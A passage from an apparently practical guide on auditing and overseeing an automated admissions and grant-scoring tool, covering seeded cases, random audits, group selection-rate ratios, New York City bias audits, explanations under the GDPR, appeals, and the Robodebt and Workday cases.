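A high rate of agreement is more ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit that found Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

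Time logs can mislead too, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Comparing the total workload with the hours available is more reliable. If the association's reviewer signs 40 decisions in a four-hour day, and a proper reading takes 20 minutes, she can have read at most 12 files properly, and only if she spent no time on the other 28.

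## Checking the system and its reviewers over time

A tool and a review that work well when the association introduces them may work less well later. Applicants change, the provider updates the software, and officers grow tired or learn to trust it. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the cases a system judges become different from those it was built on. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single result before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many results together and changes the system or how people use it. Officers reading one file at a time are unlikely to notice drift or unequal treatment of groups.

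The association needs to monitor the tool's errors, the reviewers' performance and the results for different groups. Any of these can get worse while the others look fine.

| What to monitor | Data needed | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's errors | Random files that someone judges again without seeing the score | Every quarter |
| Changes in the tool | A fixed set of old applications to run through it | Every week and after each new version |
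| The reviewers' performance | Seeded cases, and a second judgement on a sample of overrides | One seeded case a week, overrides every six months |
| Results for groups | Each applicant's group and result | Every quarter |

These intervals suit 10,000 applications a year. The 300 grant proposals are too few for quarterly figures to mean much, so a yearly check makes more sense.

### Why the override rate misleads

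Many organisations count overrides because the software records them anyway. Suppose two teams each review the association's 10,000 applications and override 332 results.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 240 | 80 |
| Right results wrongly reversed | 92 | 252 |
| Errors missed | 560 | 720 |
| Errors left | 652 | 972 |

The tool makes 800 errors on its own. Team A removes 148 and Team B adds 172, although both teams have an override rate of 3.3%.

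A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls to 2.2%, the tool may have improved until it makes only 400 errors, with Team A reviewing as well as before. That would leave 376 errors uncaught. Or the tool may still make 800 errors while the team's catch rate has dropped by about half, which would leave 768 uncaught. It is similarly hard to tell why the radiologists rejected fewer alerts each year.

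A second reader can find out whether reviewers help by checking only their overrides, because reviewers' net effect equals their right overrides minus their wrong ones. A random sample of 100 overrides from each team would be enough here, since about 72 would be right in Team A and 24 in Team B. But the errors that reviewers missed are all among the 9,668 files where they agreed with the tool, and finding those requires other methods.

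### Seeded cases

A seeded case measures the catch rate directly, because the association knows beforehand that the tool's result is wrong. Staff take an old application for which two experts have agreed on the right answer, change the name and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation. They add it to the day's real files before anybody sorts them. If the reviewer opens only 12 of 40 files, a seeded case she never opens counts as a miss, since a real error in that file would also have gone uncorrected.

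If reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate c is 30%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval with n cases is

c ± 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n),

which gives roughly 17% to 43%. That range matters in practice. With the tool's error rate at 8%, reviewers with a catch rate of 30% reduce errors as long as they wrongly reverse less than 2.6% of right results. At 17%, the limit is 1.5%. If reviewers caught only 8 of the next 50, the drop could still be chance. An interval of five points either way would take about 320 seeded errors.

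Seeded cases are a poor way to measure wrong reversals, because a reviewer who wrongly reverses 1% of correct results would make only about one such error in every 100 correct seeded cases. Checking real overrides finds these errors much faster.

Testing staff this way involves some deception. The association should tell officers that it uses seeded cases, though not which files they are, and should use the results to improve workloads, screens and training. The numbers are too small to judge individual officers anyway. If five officers share 50 cases, each sees ten, and an officer who catches three of ten could have a true catch rate between about 7% and 65%.

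Applicants need protection too. Nobody should attach a false recommendation to a live application, because an officer who missed it would harm the applicant. The software must also keep seeded cases out of the association's statistics and the tool's training data. Reading 50 files properly takes about 17 hours, which lengthens the wait for everyone else.

An officer who recognises a test will probably read it more carefully, which makes the measured catch rate too high. Officers can recognise a test easily if the scans are too clean, the referee never answers the telephone, or test files always arrive on a Monday. To make tests harder to recognise, a colleague can play the referee and software can choose the days at random. The association can also ask officers to flag any file they suspect is a test. If they flag most of the test files and few real ones, the measured catch rate is unreliable.

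Too many tests also change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because people check more when they expect errors. Fifty seeded errors spread over a year would hardly change the share of wrong results officers see, but 50 in one week would raise it from 8% to about 26%.

### Random audit samples

Seeded cases contain only the faults someone has already thought of, but a random audit can find others. An auditor picks files at random from all decisions, including those no officer opened, and judges each one without seeing the tool's score or the officer's decision. Comparing her judgment with the score and the decision shows whether the tool was wrong and whether the review corrected it.

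If a fault affects a share p of all files, the chance that one random file is free of it is 1 − p. The chance of seeing at least one instance in n files is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects 1% of cases, an auditor who reads a random sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If it affects 0.1% of cases, or ten applicants a year, the chance is only 26%, and she would need to read about 3,000 files to reach 95%. These figures assume that she recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she recognises it half the time, her chance of finding the 1% fault in 300 files falls from 95% to 78%.

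The same sample gives an estimate of the tool's error rate. If 24 of the 300 results are wrong, the rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 11%. Auditors also make mistakes, and one who misjudged 3% of files would add about eight false errors to the 24 real ones. A second expert should therefore settle every disagreement between the auditor and the tool.

Under the compromise suggested for her workload, the association's reviewer already reads two random files a day, or about 500 a year. These could serve as the audit sample if a colleague judged them afresh, since the reviewer can't audit herself.

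### Refused applicants leave no record of how they would have done

An audit checks whether decisions follow the criteria. To learn whether the criteria select good members, the association has to follow what people do after they join, and it has no such data on the people it refused. Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but only among applicants who appeal.

Suppose the tool gives low scores to applicants who trained abroad, and the association refuses nearly all of them. Its membership records will then include almost nobody who trained abroad, so the records can't show that the refusals were a mistake. If the provider retrains the tool on them, the new version will have no better basis for judging such applicants.

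The safer remedy is to have an independent expert reassess a random sample of refused applications, which gives the association an answer within weeks. If she reads only the form the tool read, she may miss the same facts, so she should also telephone some of the applicants or their employers. Even then, she can determine only whether the applicants met the criteria.

The association can go further with limited random admission, in which it admits a few applicants by lot from among those the tool would refuse, then compares their later records with those of other members. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 files nearest the cut-off are refusals. On the figures used earlier, 150 of those are wrong. Admitting 100 of the 500 by lot would let in about 30 qualified people, which saves €90,000 at €3,000 for each wrong refusal, and 70 unqualified ones, which costs €35,000 at €500 each. The net gain of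 €55,000 suggests that the cut-off is too strict. Admitting 100 by lot from all 4,000 refusals would let in about 10 qualified people and 90 unqualified ones, at a net cost of €15,000.

A lottery treats similar applicants differently, so the association should announce it in its rules. It could also make the admissions provisional and supervise the new members' work. Random admission would be indefensible for surgeons. The results of a lottery also take years to arrive. Records kept elsewhere can provide some of the missing information more easily, as when Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn, but a new job shows only that another employer hired the person.

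### Comparing results between groups

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who are successful. The selection-rate ratio, which American regulators call the impact ratio, is

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a procedure substantially disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

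Suppose 2,000 of the association's applicants trained abroad and the tool would admit 900 of them, or 45%. It would admit 5,100 of the other 8,000, or about 64%. The ratio is 0.71. To check that such a gap isn't chance, Bommasani and colleagues use the standard test

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96, ignoring the sign, counts as statistically significant. Here it is about 15. If the association had only 100 applicants and admitted them at the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.71 but z would be about 1.5, which could easily be chance.

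A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool is wrong, because a smaller share of applicants in one group may meet the criteria. A ratio of 1 can hide unfair treatment, for example if the tool refuses qualified people from one group and admits unqualified people from the same group in their place. The association therefore has to compare wrong refusals across groups too. A random sample of 300 files would include only about 60 from applicants trained abroad, so the association should draw extra files from small groups.

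Overall figures can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across all the pymetrics applications that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of those with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. The association should calculate the ratio for each branch of the profession and each route of entry.

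### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required employers to publish such ratios since July 2023. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

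The city's rules limit the law to tools that decide alone, outweigh every other criterion or overrule people's conclusions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs was only one factor among several.

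An employer also has a financial reason not to check its system. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more, so publishing a poor ratio may be riskier than publishing nothing.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas 96% of the individual ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues had found were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%.

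Missing data makes all these ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

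Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may include little or no data on that employer's own applicants. Auditors may also use invented test data when real data is too scarce, and some drew applicants' scores from a random number generator. The rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

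For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group above the median score. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi et al., 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. Half of each group could score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even if 9% of one group and 1% of the other got an interview. It is better to compare the groups at the cut-off the organisation uses.

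Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law also does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An audit of the tool alone cannot show whether reviewers reduce a disparity or add to it, so the association should calculate the ratio twice, once for the tool's results and once for the final decisions.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. They also phoned the city's helpline with test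 complaints, a kind of seeded case, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

That result casts doubt on what the department had told the city council six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time said the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The city's technology office could have helped, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department did not use it consistently.

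The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The department's priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much attention bias audits will get.

New York's experience is a good reason to publish results by group, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. It is not evidence that publication reduces discrimination, because nobody can tell how many employers should have published results but did not.

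### When the provider changes the model

A yearly audit can be out of date within a week if the provider replaces the model behind the tool. The association may not notice, because the screen looks the same and the scores use the same scale.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how much bias can change from one model to another. They gave 14 language models pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, which were typical of either White or Black Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, a later model from the same company, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer that had raised Black applicants' scores to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have made the bias worse by keeping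 that adjustment after switching to GPT-4o-mini.

The four-fifths rule would not have caught any of this. If a model advances half of all White candidates, a gap of 2.12 percentage points gives a ratio of about 0.96, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. Paired tests are more sensitive because the two candidates differ only in name. They also require no data on real applicants' race or later performance. But they need many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, so 200 pairs would produce about 12 differences, too few to show a pattern. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs. Software can run thousands of pairs cheaply, but it tests only the differences that someone has chosen to vary. These results for general-purpose models also may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool.

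The association can detect most changes by running a fixed set of, say, 200 old applications through the tool every week. If the tool normally gives the same file the same score, any difference means something has changed. If scores vary a little from run to run, the association first has to measure the normal variation. It should not give the provider the right answers, since the provider could then adjust the tool to pass the test.

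The contract should require notice of every change, a version number on every result, and access to the old version while the association tests the new one. Without version numbers, later comparisons may be impossible. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether differences between a tool's 2023 and 2024 audits came from a new version or from different data. Old tests may also count for less in court. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that under California's employment regulations, when an employer relies on bias testing as a defence, it matters how recent the testing is.

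### When to pause the system, and who decides

An organisation should set its conditions for pausing a system before it needs them. Once a problem appears, those who bought the tool have a reason to explain it away, and a growing queue makes people reluctant to pause the system. The association might use the following conditions.

| Evidence | Who may act | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model changes without notice, or results on the fixed set change | Any officer | The tool stops until the new version passes its tests |
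| Three files show the same fault, such as an unread type of certificate | Any officer | People handle all applications of that kind |
| An audit of 100 random files finds 14 or more errors | The tool's named owner | The tool stops while staff look for the cause |
| A group's ratio is below 0.8, the gap is significant, and the group has more wrong refusals | The tool's named owner | The tool's refusals stop, and people re-read recent ones |
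| Reviewers reverse more right results than they correct errors | The tool's named owner | The tool keeps running, and the association changes the review |

Any officer should be able to pause the tool without permission, but only the committee should be able to restart it. A needless pause causes a few days' delay, while a faulty tool may wrongly refuse people every day it runs. The provider can advise but shouldn't have a veto.

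The threshold of 14 errors balances false alarms against missed faults. If the tool is still wrong in 8% of cases, chance alone will produce 14 or more errors in about 3% of samples, or roughly one false alarm in nine years of quarterly audits. If the error rate doubles to 16%, the next audit will detect the change about three times in four. A threshold of 10 would detect a doubling more reliably but would raise a false alarm more than once a year.

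The committee can also reduce the tool's authority in steps. For grant scores, it could use the adjustable weights that Dixon proposes and halve the tool's weight while it investigates.

When the tool stops, the association should hold all unsent letters and tell the applicants about the delay. Officers should take the waiting files in order of arrival or urgency, because the tool's ranking may be wrong. A reviewer who can properly read 12 files a day will fall behind by 28 a day, or 560 in four weeks, so the plan needs to name the colleagues who will help her. The association should also pause deadlines that would count against applicants, such as the 14 days for a missing certificate.

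Some of the affected decisions will already have taken effect. If the fault began with an update six weeks earlier, the tool has recommended about 480 refusals since then, and re-reading them would take 160 hours. The association should reopen those cases itself, starting with the applicants who are losing work. Withdrawing a mistaken admission is harder to justify, because the new member has done nothing wrong and may have turned down other work, so checking her competence is usually fairer than removing her.

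## Appeals, explanations and responsibility

Audits find wrong refusals that nobody has complained about. An appeal relies on the applicant to point out the mistake, which she can do only if she knows there is something to object to. The association therefore has to plan for appeals, starting with the refusal letter, and decide who will be responsible for the mistakes they reveal.

### The refusal letter

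If the association refuses the applicant who trained abroad under a scheme its form doesn't list, it should tell her in the letter what part the tool played, why she failed, and how to reach someone who can change the result. People who don't know that software assessed them have little reason to question it. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts see this as a possible reason there have been so few lawsuits over AI hiring tools.

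American states have begun to write these steps into law, and California's SB 947 is one of several measures with notice duties for employers. Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with one whose duties continue after the decision. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's survey of state rules, an employer there must give notice before it uses the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must explain to the applicant in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. If the applicant asks, the employer must let her correct her data and have someone reconsider the decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

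From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to state an AI assessment tool's trade name and the kinds of data it analyses. The trade name may be the most useful item, because people rejected by different employers could then discover that the same product had assessed them all.

The association should send its explanation with the refusal and count the appeal deadline from that day. If applicants have to request an explanation, those who wrongly assume the refusal was right will never ask for one.

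### What an explanation must contain

The leading European judgment on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

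The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough, so she still got nothing more. The information she had been given made little sense. It included a score that showed very good credit standing, and the agency said it had given certain data about her equal weight, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month.

CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. His answer included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check her own.

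The EU court, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed their result.

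What researchers call a counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the result. For example, a professional association could write to an applicant, "The tool counted two years of supervised practice, from page 4 of your form. We require three. With three, it would have recommended admission." If the tool had missed her training abroad, she would see that immediately. A list of 200 weighted variables would contain more information but would probably help her less.

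A counterfactual can also mislead, because several changes might each have reversed the result and whoever writes the letter can choose the one that is hardest to dispute. It also does not show whether three years is a sensible requirement.

The words "actually applied" matter because a language model can write a convincing reason that had no effect on the score. Staff can test this by changing the fact the explanation cites in a copy of the file and running it again. If the tool still refuses the applicant when the copy shows three years of practice, the explanation was wrong, and the association should not send it.

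The court held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

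This compromise is sensible but slow. The judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. The association should therefore agree with its provider in advance what it may tell applicants.

The judgment also covers only automated decisions as defined in Article 22. An applicant refused by an officer who really read her file may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation under the GDPR than one refused by software. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap for high-risk systems, because it covers decisions people make based on a system's output. The simplest approach for the association would be to give everyone the same kind of explanation.

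### A hearing by someone new to the case

The officer who refused the applicant is a poor choice to hear the appeal, because the officer already has an answer in mind and would have to admit a mistake to change it. A new reviewer should read the file and the applicant's reply and write down a provisional view before looking at the score or the first decision. The reviewer should then read the officer's reasons, because the officer may have learned something by telephone that isn't in the application.

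The appeal reviewer also needs the power to admit the applicant directly. If she can only send the case back with a comment, the officer who made the mistake decides whether to correct it. She should not report to the officer's manager. She must also be able to accept evidence that the form has no space for, such as a letter from a supervisor abroad.

An appeal can take weeks, and the wait puts someone at a disadvantage. A first-time applicant usually has to wait for the outcome before being admitted. A member facing expulsion should normally keep her membership until the hearing is over, unless she endangers clients. The Uber drivers in the case behind the Dutch fine lost their income before they could contest the decision.

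Appeals are hardest when the tool has correctly applied a bad criterion. Ji's complaint that such procedures treat the criterion as settled applies here. The reviewer should not change the criterion for one person, since everyone else was judged by it. But she should be able to refer the criterion to the committee, which should have to reply by a fixed date.

### Why few successful appeals prove little

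Suppose officers correct none of the tool's 400 wrong refusals before the letters go out. If 5% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, the association hears from 20 of them. If 12 succeed, 388 errors stand. Some of the 3,600 applicants it rightly refused will also appeal. Suppose 2% do, and all 72 appeals fail.

The association's annual report would then show 4,000 refusals, 92 appeals and 12 reversals. A board member could easily conclude that only 0.3% of refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 10%.

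The number of successful appeals is

S = W × a × s,

where W is the number of wrong refusals, a the share of those applicants who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed. Here it is 400 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 12. A much better tool with 30 wrong refusals would also produce 12 reversals if half of those applicants appealed and 80% of them won. The number of reversals alone cannot distinguish the two tools. The association needs an estimate of W from its audit samples, and can then work out that appeals correct about 3% of wrong refusals.

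Making appeals easier helps, but not enough. If the appeal rate doubled to 10%, the association would correct 24 errors instead of 12. Even if all 400 appealed, 160 would lose at the present success rate. People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who writes the language well and has time to gather documents will find it easier to appeal than someone working two jobs, so the association should compare both appeal rates and refusal rates between groups.

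The eight wrongly refused applicants who appealed and lost did everything the association asked of them, and a person still confirmed the mistake. A second reviewer could decide a random sample of failed appeals again without knowing the original result. That would show whether the hearings work, which the association cannot tell from the success rate alone.

### Correcting one case and finding the others

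When the association admits an applicant on appeal, it should also date her membership from the day it should have admitted her, correct its records, and tell anyone it informed of the refusal that the decision has changed. It also has to remove the refusal from the provider's training data, or the next version of the tool will learn from a withdrawn decision.

Staff should then find out who else had the same problem. Suppose five of the 12 successful appeals involve the foreign training scheme, and a search finds 90 refused applicants who trained under it, including those five. Reading the 90 files takes 30 hours at 20 minutes each and shows that 50 of the refusals were wrong. The association can now correct 45 more errors, almost four times as many as the appeals corrected, leaving 343 uncorrected.

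Most of those 45 people never complained, and some may have given up on the profession. The association has to write to them and offer admission without making them appeal. It also has to add the scheme to the form, or it will need to repeat the search next year.

A search like this depends on someone being responsible for it, because the appeal reviewer's work ends when she decides her case and the officer has new files to read. The other 45 refusals will probably stand unless someone has to explain why they should.

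### Answering to a forum

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, an auditor or a manager.

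By this definition, the association is accountable only if someone outside the team that runs the tool can ask why 388 errors went uncorrected, judge the answer, and act on it. Publishing a yearly report on the tool is not enough, nor is naming an owner whom nobody may question.

This kind of accountability comes too late to prevent the harm a forum is judging, although people who expect questions may behave better beforehand. They may also spend their time producing records to satisfy the forum. Different forums can have conflicting expectations. For example, the association's existing members might praise a committee for a strict cut-off that a court would condemn. Jonathan Koppell, an American political scientist, studied an organisation that tried to satisfy incompatible expectations, and in 2005 he called the result "multiple accountabilities disorder".

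Applicants have no vote in the association, so they need a forum of their own. An independent appeal panel, or a committee member chosen from outside the profession, would partly meet that need.

### Who can fairly take the blame

Even with a forum in place, it may be hard to find the right actor. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator cannot predict what it will do, and blaming them would be unjust. Suppose the association's provider retrains the tool on membership records, and it starts to mark down people who took career breaks, a rule that nobody chose and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

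Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design a system, whether to use one they cannot predict, and who will answer for it. This seems the better view for assessment systems. The committee could not have foreseen the penalty for career breaks, but it can still be held responsible, because it knew the tool would make errors it could not predict and could have arranged audits to catch them. Many tools also change only when people at the provider decide to release a new version.

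Matthias's argument still has some force when everyone took reasonable care and an applicant was harmed anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves moral blame in such a case, but the association can compensate her, since an organisation can pay for a harm that was nobody's fault.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines how people assigned blame after accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Blame centred on the operators and pilots, although they shared control with automated systems that had left them poorly placed to understand what was happening. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

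At the association, this would be the officer named on the refusal letter. Matthias's question of who deserves blame is compatible with Elish's description of who gets it.

Her evidence is a few well-known accidents, which show that this can happen but give little indication of how often. Operators also sometimes deserve part of the blame. The Air France pilots made serious mistakes, and a careless officer could use the idea as an excuse. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for oversight offer a way to tell when blaming the officer is fair. An officer who met them can fairly answer for her mistake, but if she had four hours for 40 files, whoever gave her that workload should answer for it.

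### Robodebt

Robodebt, which involved no AI, is the best-documented case of an organisation that kept using an automated system after being warned about it. The Australian government compared the yearly income the tax office held for each welfare recipient with the fortnightly income the person had reported. If the figures didn't match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

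A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. The system would calculate a debt, and she would have to disprove it, perhaps by finding payslips several years old. The arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet. The damage came from a bad rule, which the government applied to hundreds of thousands of people after removing most of the human checking.

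A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It found that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out that advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed.

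Several people could have stopped the scheme at that point. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question about the change in legal advice. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

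Appeals gave the government another chance to correct the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because a yearly average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned, but it did not reopen similar cases or challenge the rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have affected the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. The scheme continued for more than two years after these rulings began.

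In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averages in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

The consequences for individuals were fairly light. In September 2024, an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left the service. In February 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission opened an investigation into six people, after initially declining to. In Bovens's terms, the Royal Commission was an excellent forum for questions and judgement, but it could not impose consequences itself.

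Robodebt is also an exception to Elish's pattern, because the commission put much of the blame on ministers and senior officials rather than on the staff who processed the notices. But the commission had powers to obtain documents and question witnesses that few organisations would give to anyone investigating them.

In a first settlement, approved in 2021, the government refunded or cancelled debts of about A$1.76 billion and paid A$112 million in compensation. The commission's findings led to further claims, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, in a deal that a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

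AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax and income tests. Without that exemption, a payment for unlawful welfare debts could reduce the recipient's welfare benefits. In August 2026, the company that financed the lawsuit went to an appeals court over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

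### When the provider may have to answer

The Australian government built the Robodebt system itself, but most organisations buy their assessment systems. An American lawsuit is testing whether the seller can be liable as well as the buyer.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through personnel software that Workday sells to employers, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

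Judge Rita Lin let most of the case go ahead in July 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) starts from the federal discrimination laws, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. A company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional employment function, such as rejecting candidates, whether people or software carry out that function.

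This does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet is not responsible, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, recommend some candidates and reject others, according to the complaint.

Lin also described a gap that the agent theory would close. A provider could secretly build a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sell it to unsuspecting employers. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so without agent liability it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal version of Matthias's gap, although in this example a person is plainly to blame but would not be legally liable.

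Mobley lost other parts of his case. Lin held that Workday is not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim that it discriminated on purpose. The remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

The case has grown since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not cover job applicants, HR Dive reports. Three months later she allowed claims under California law as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that this law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. In the latest ruling, Lin refused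 to let Workday appeal the age question before the case is over, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026.

The judge has yet to decide whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether it discriminates, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to reject that argument and to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

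Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of whether the software treated groups differently, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway.

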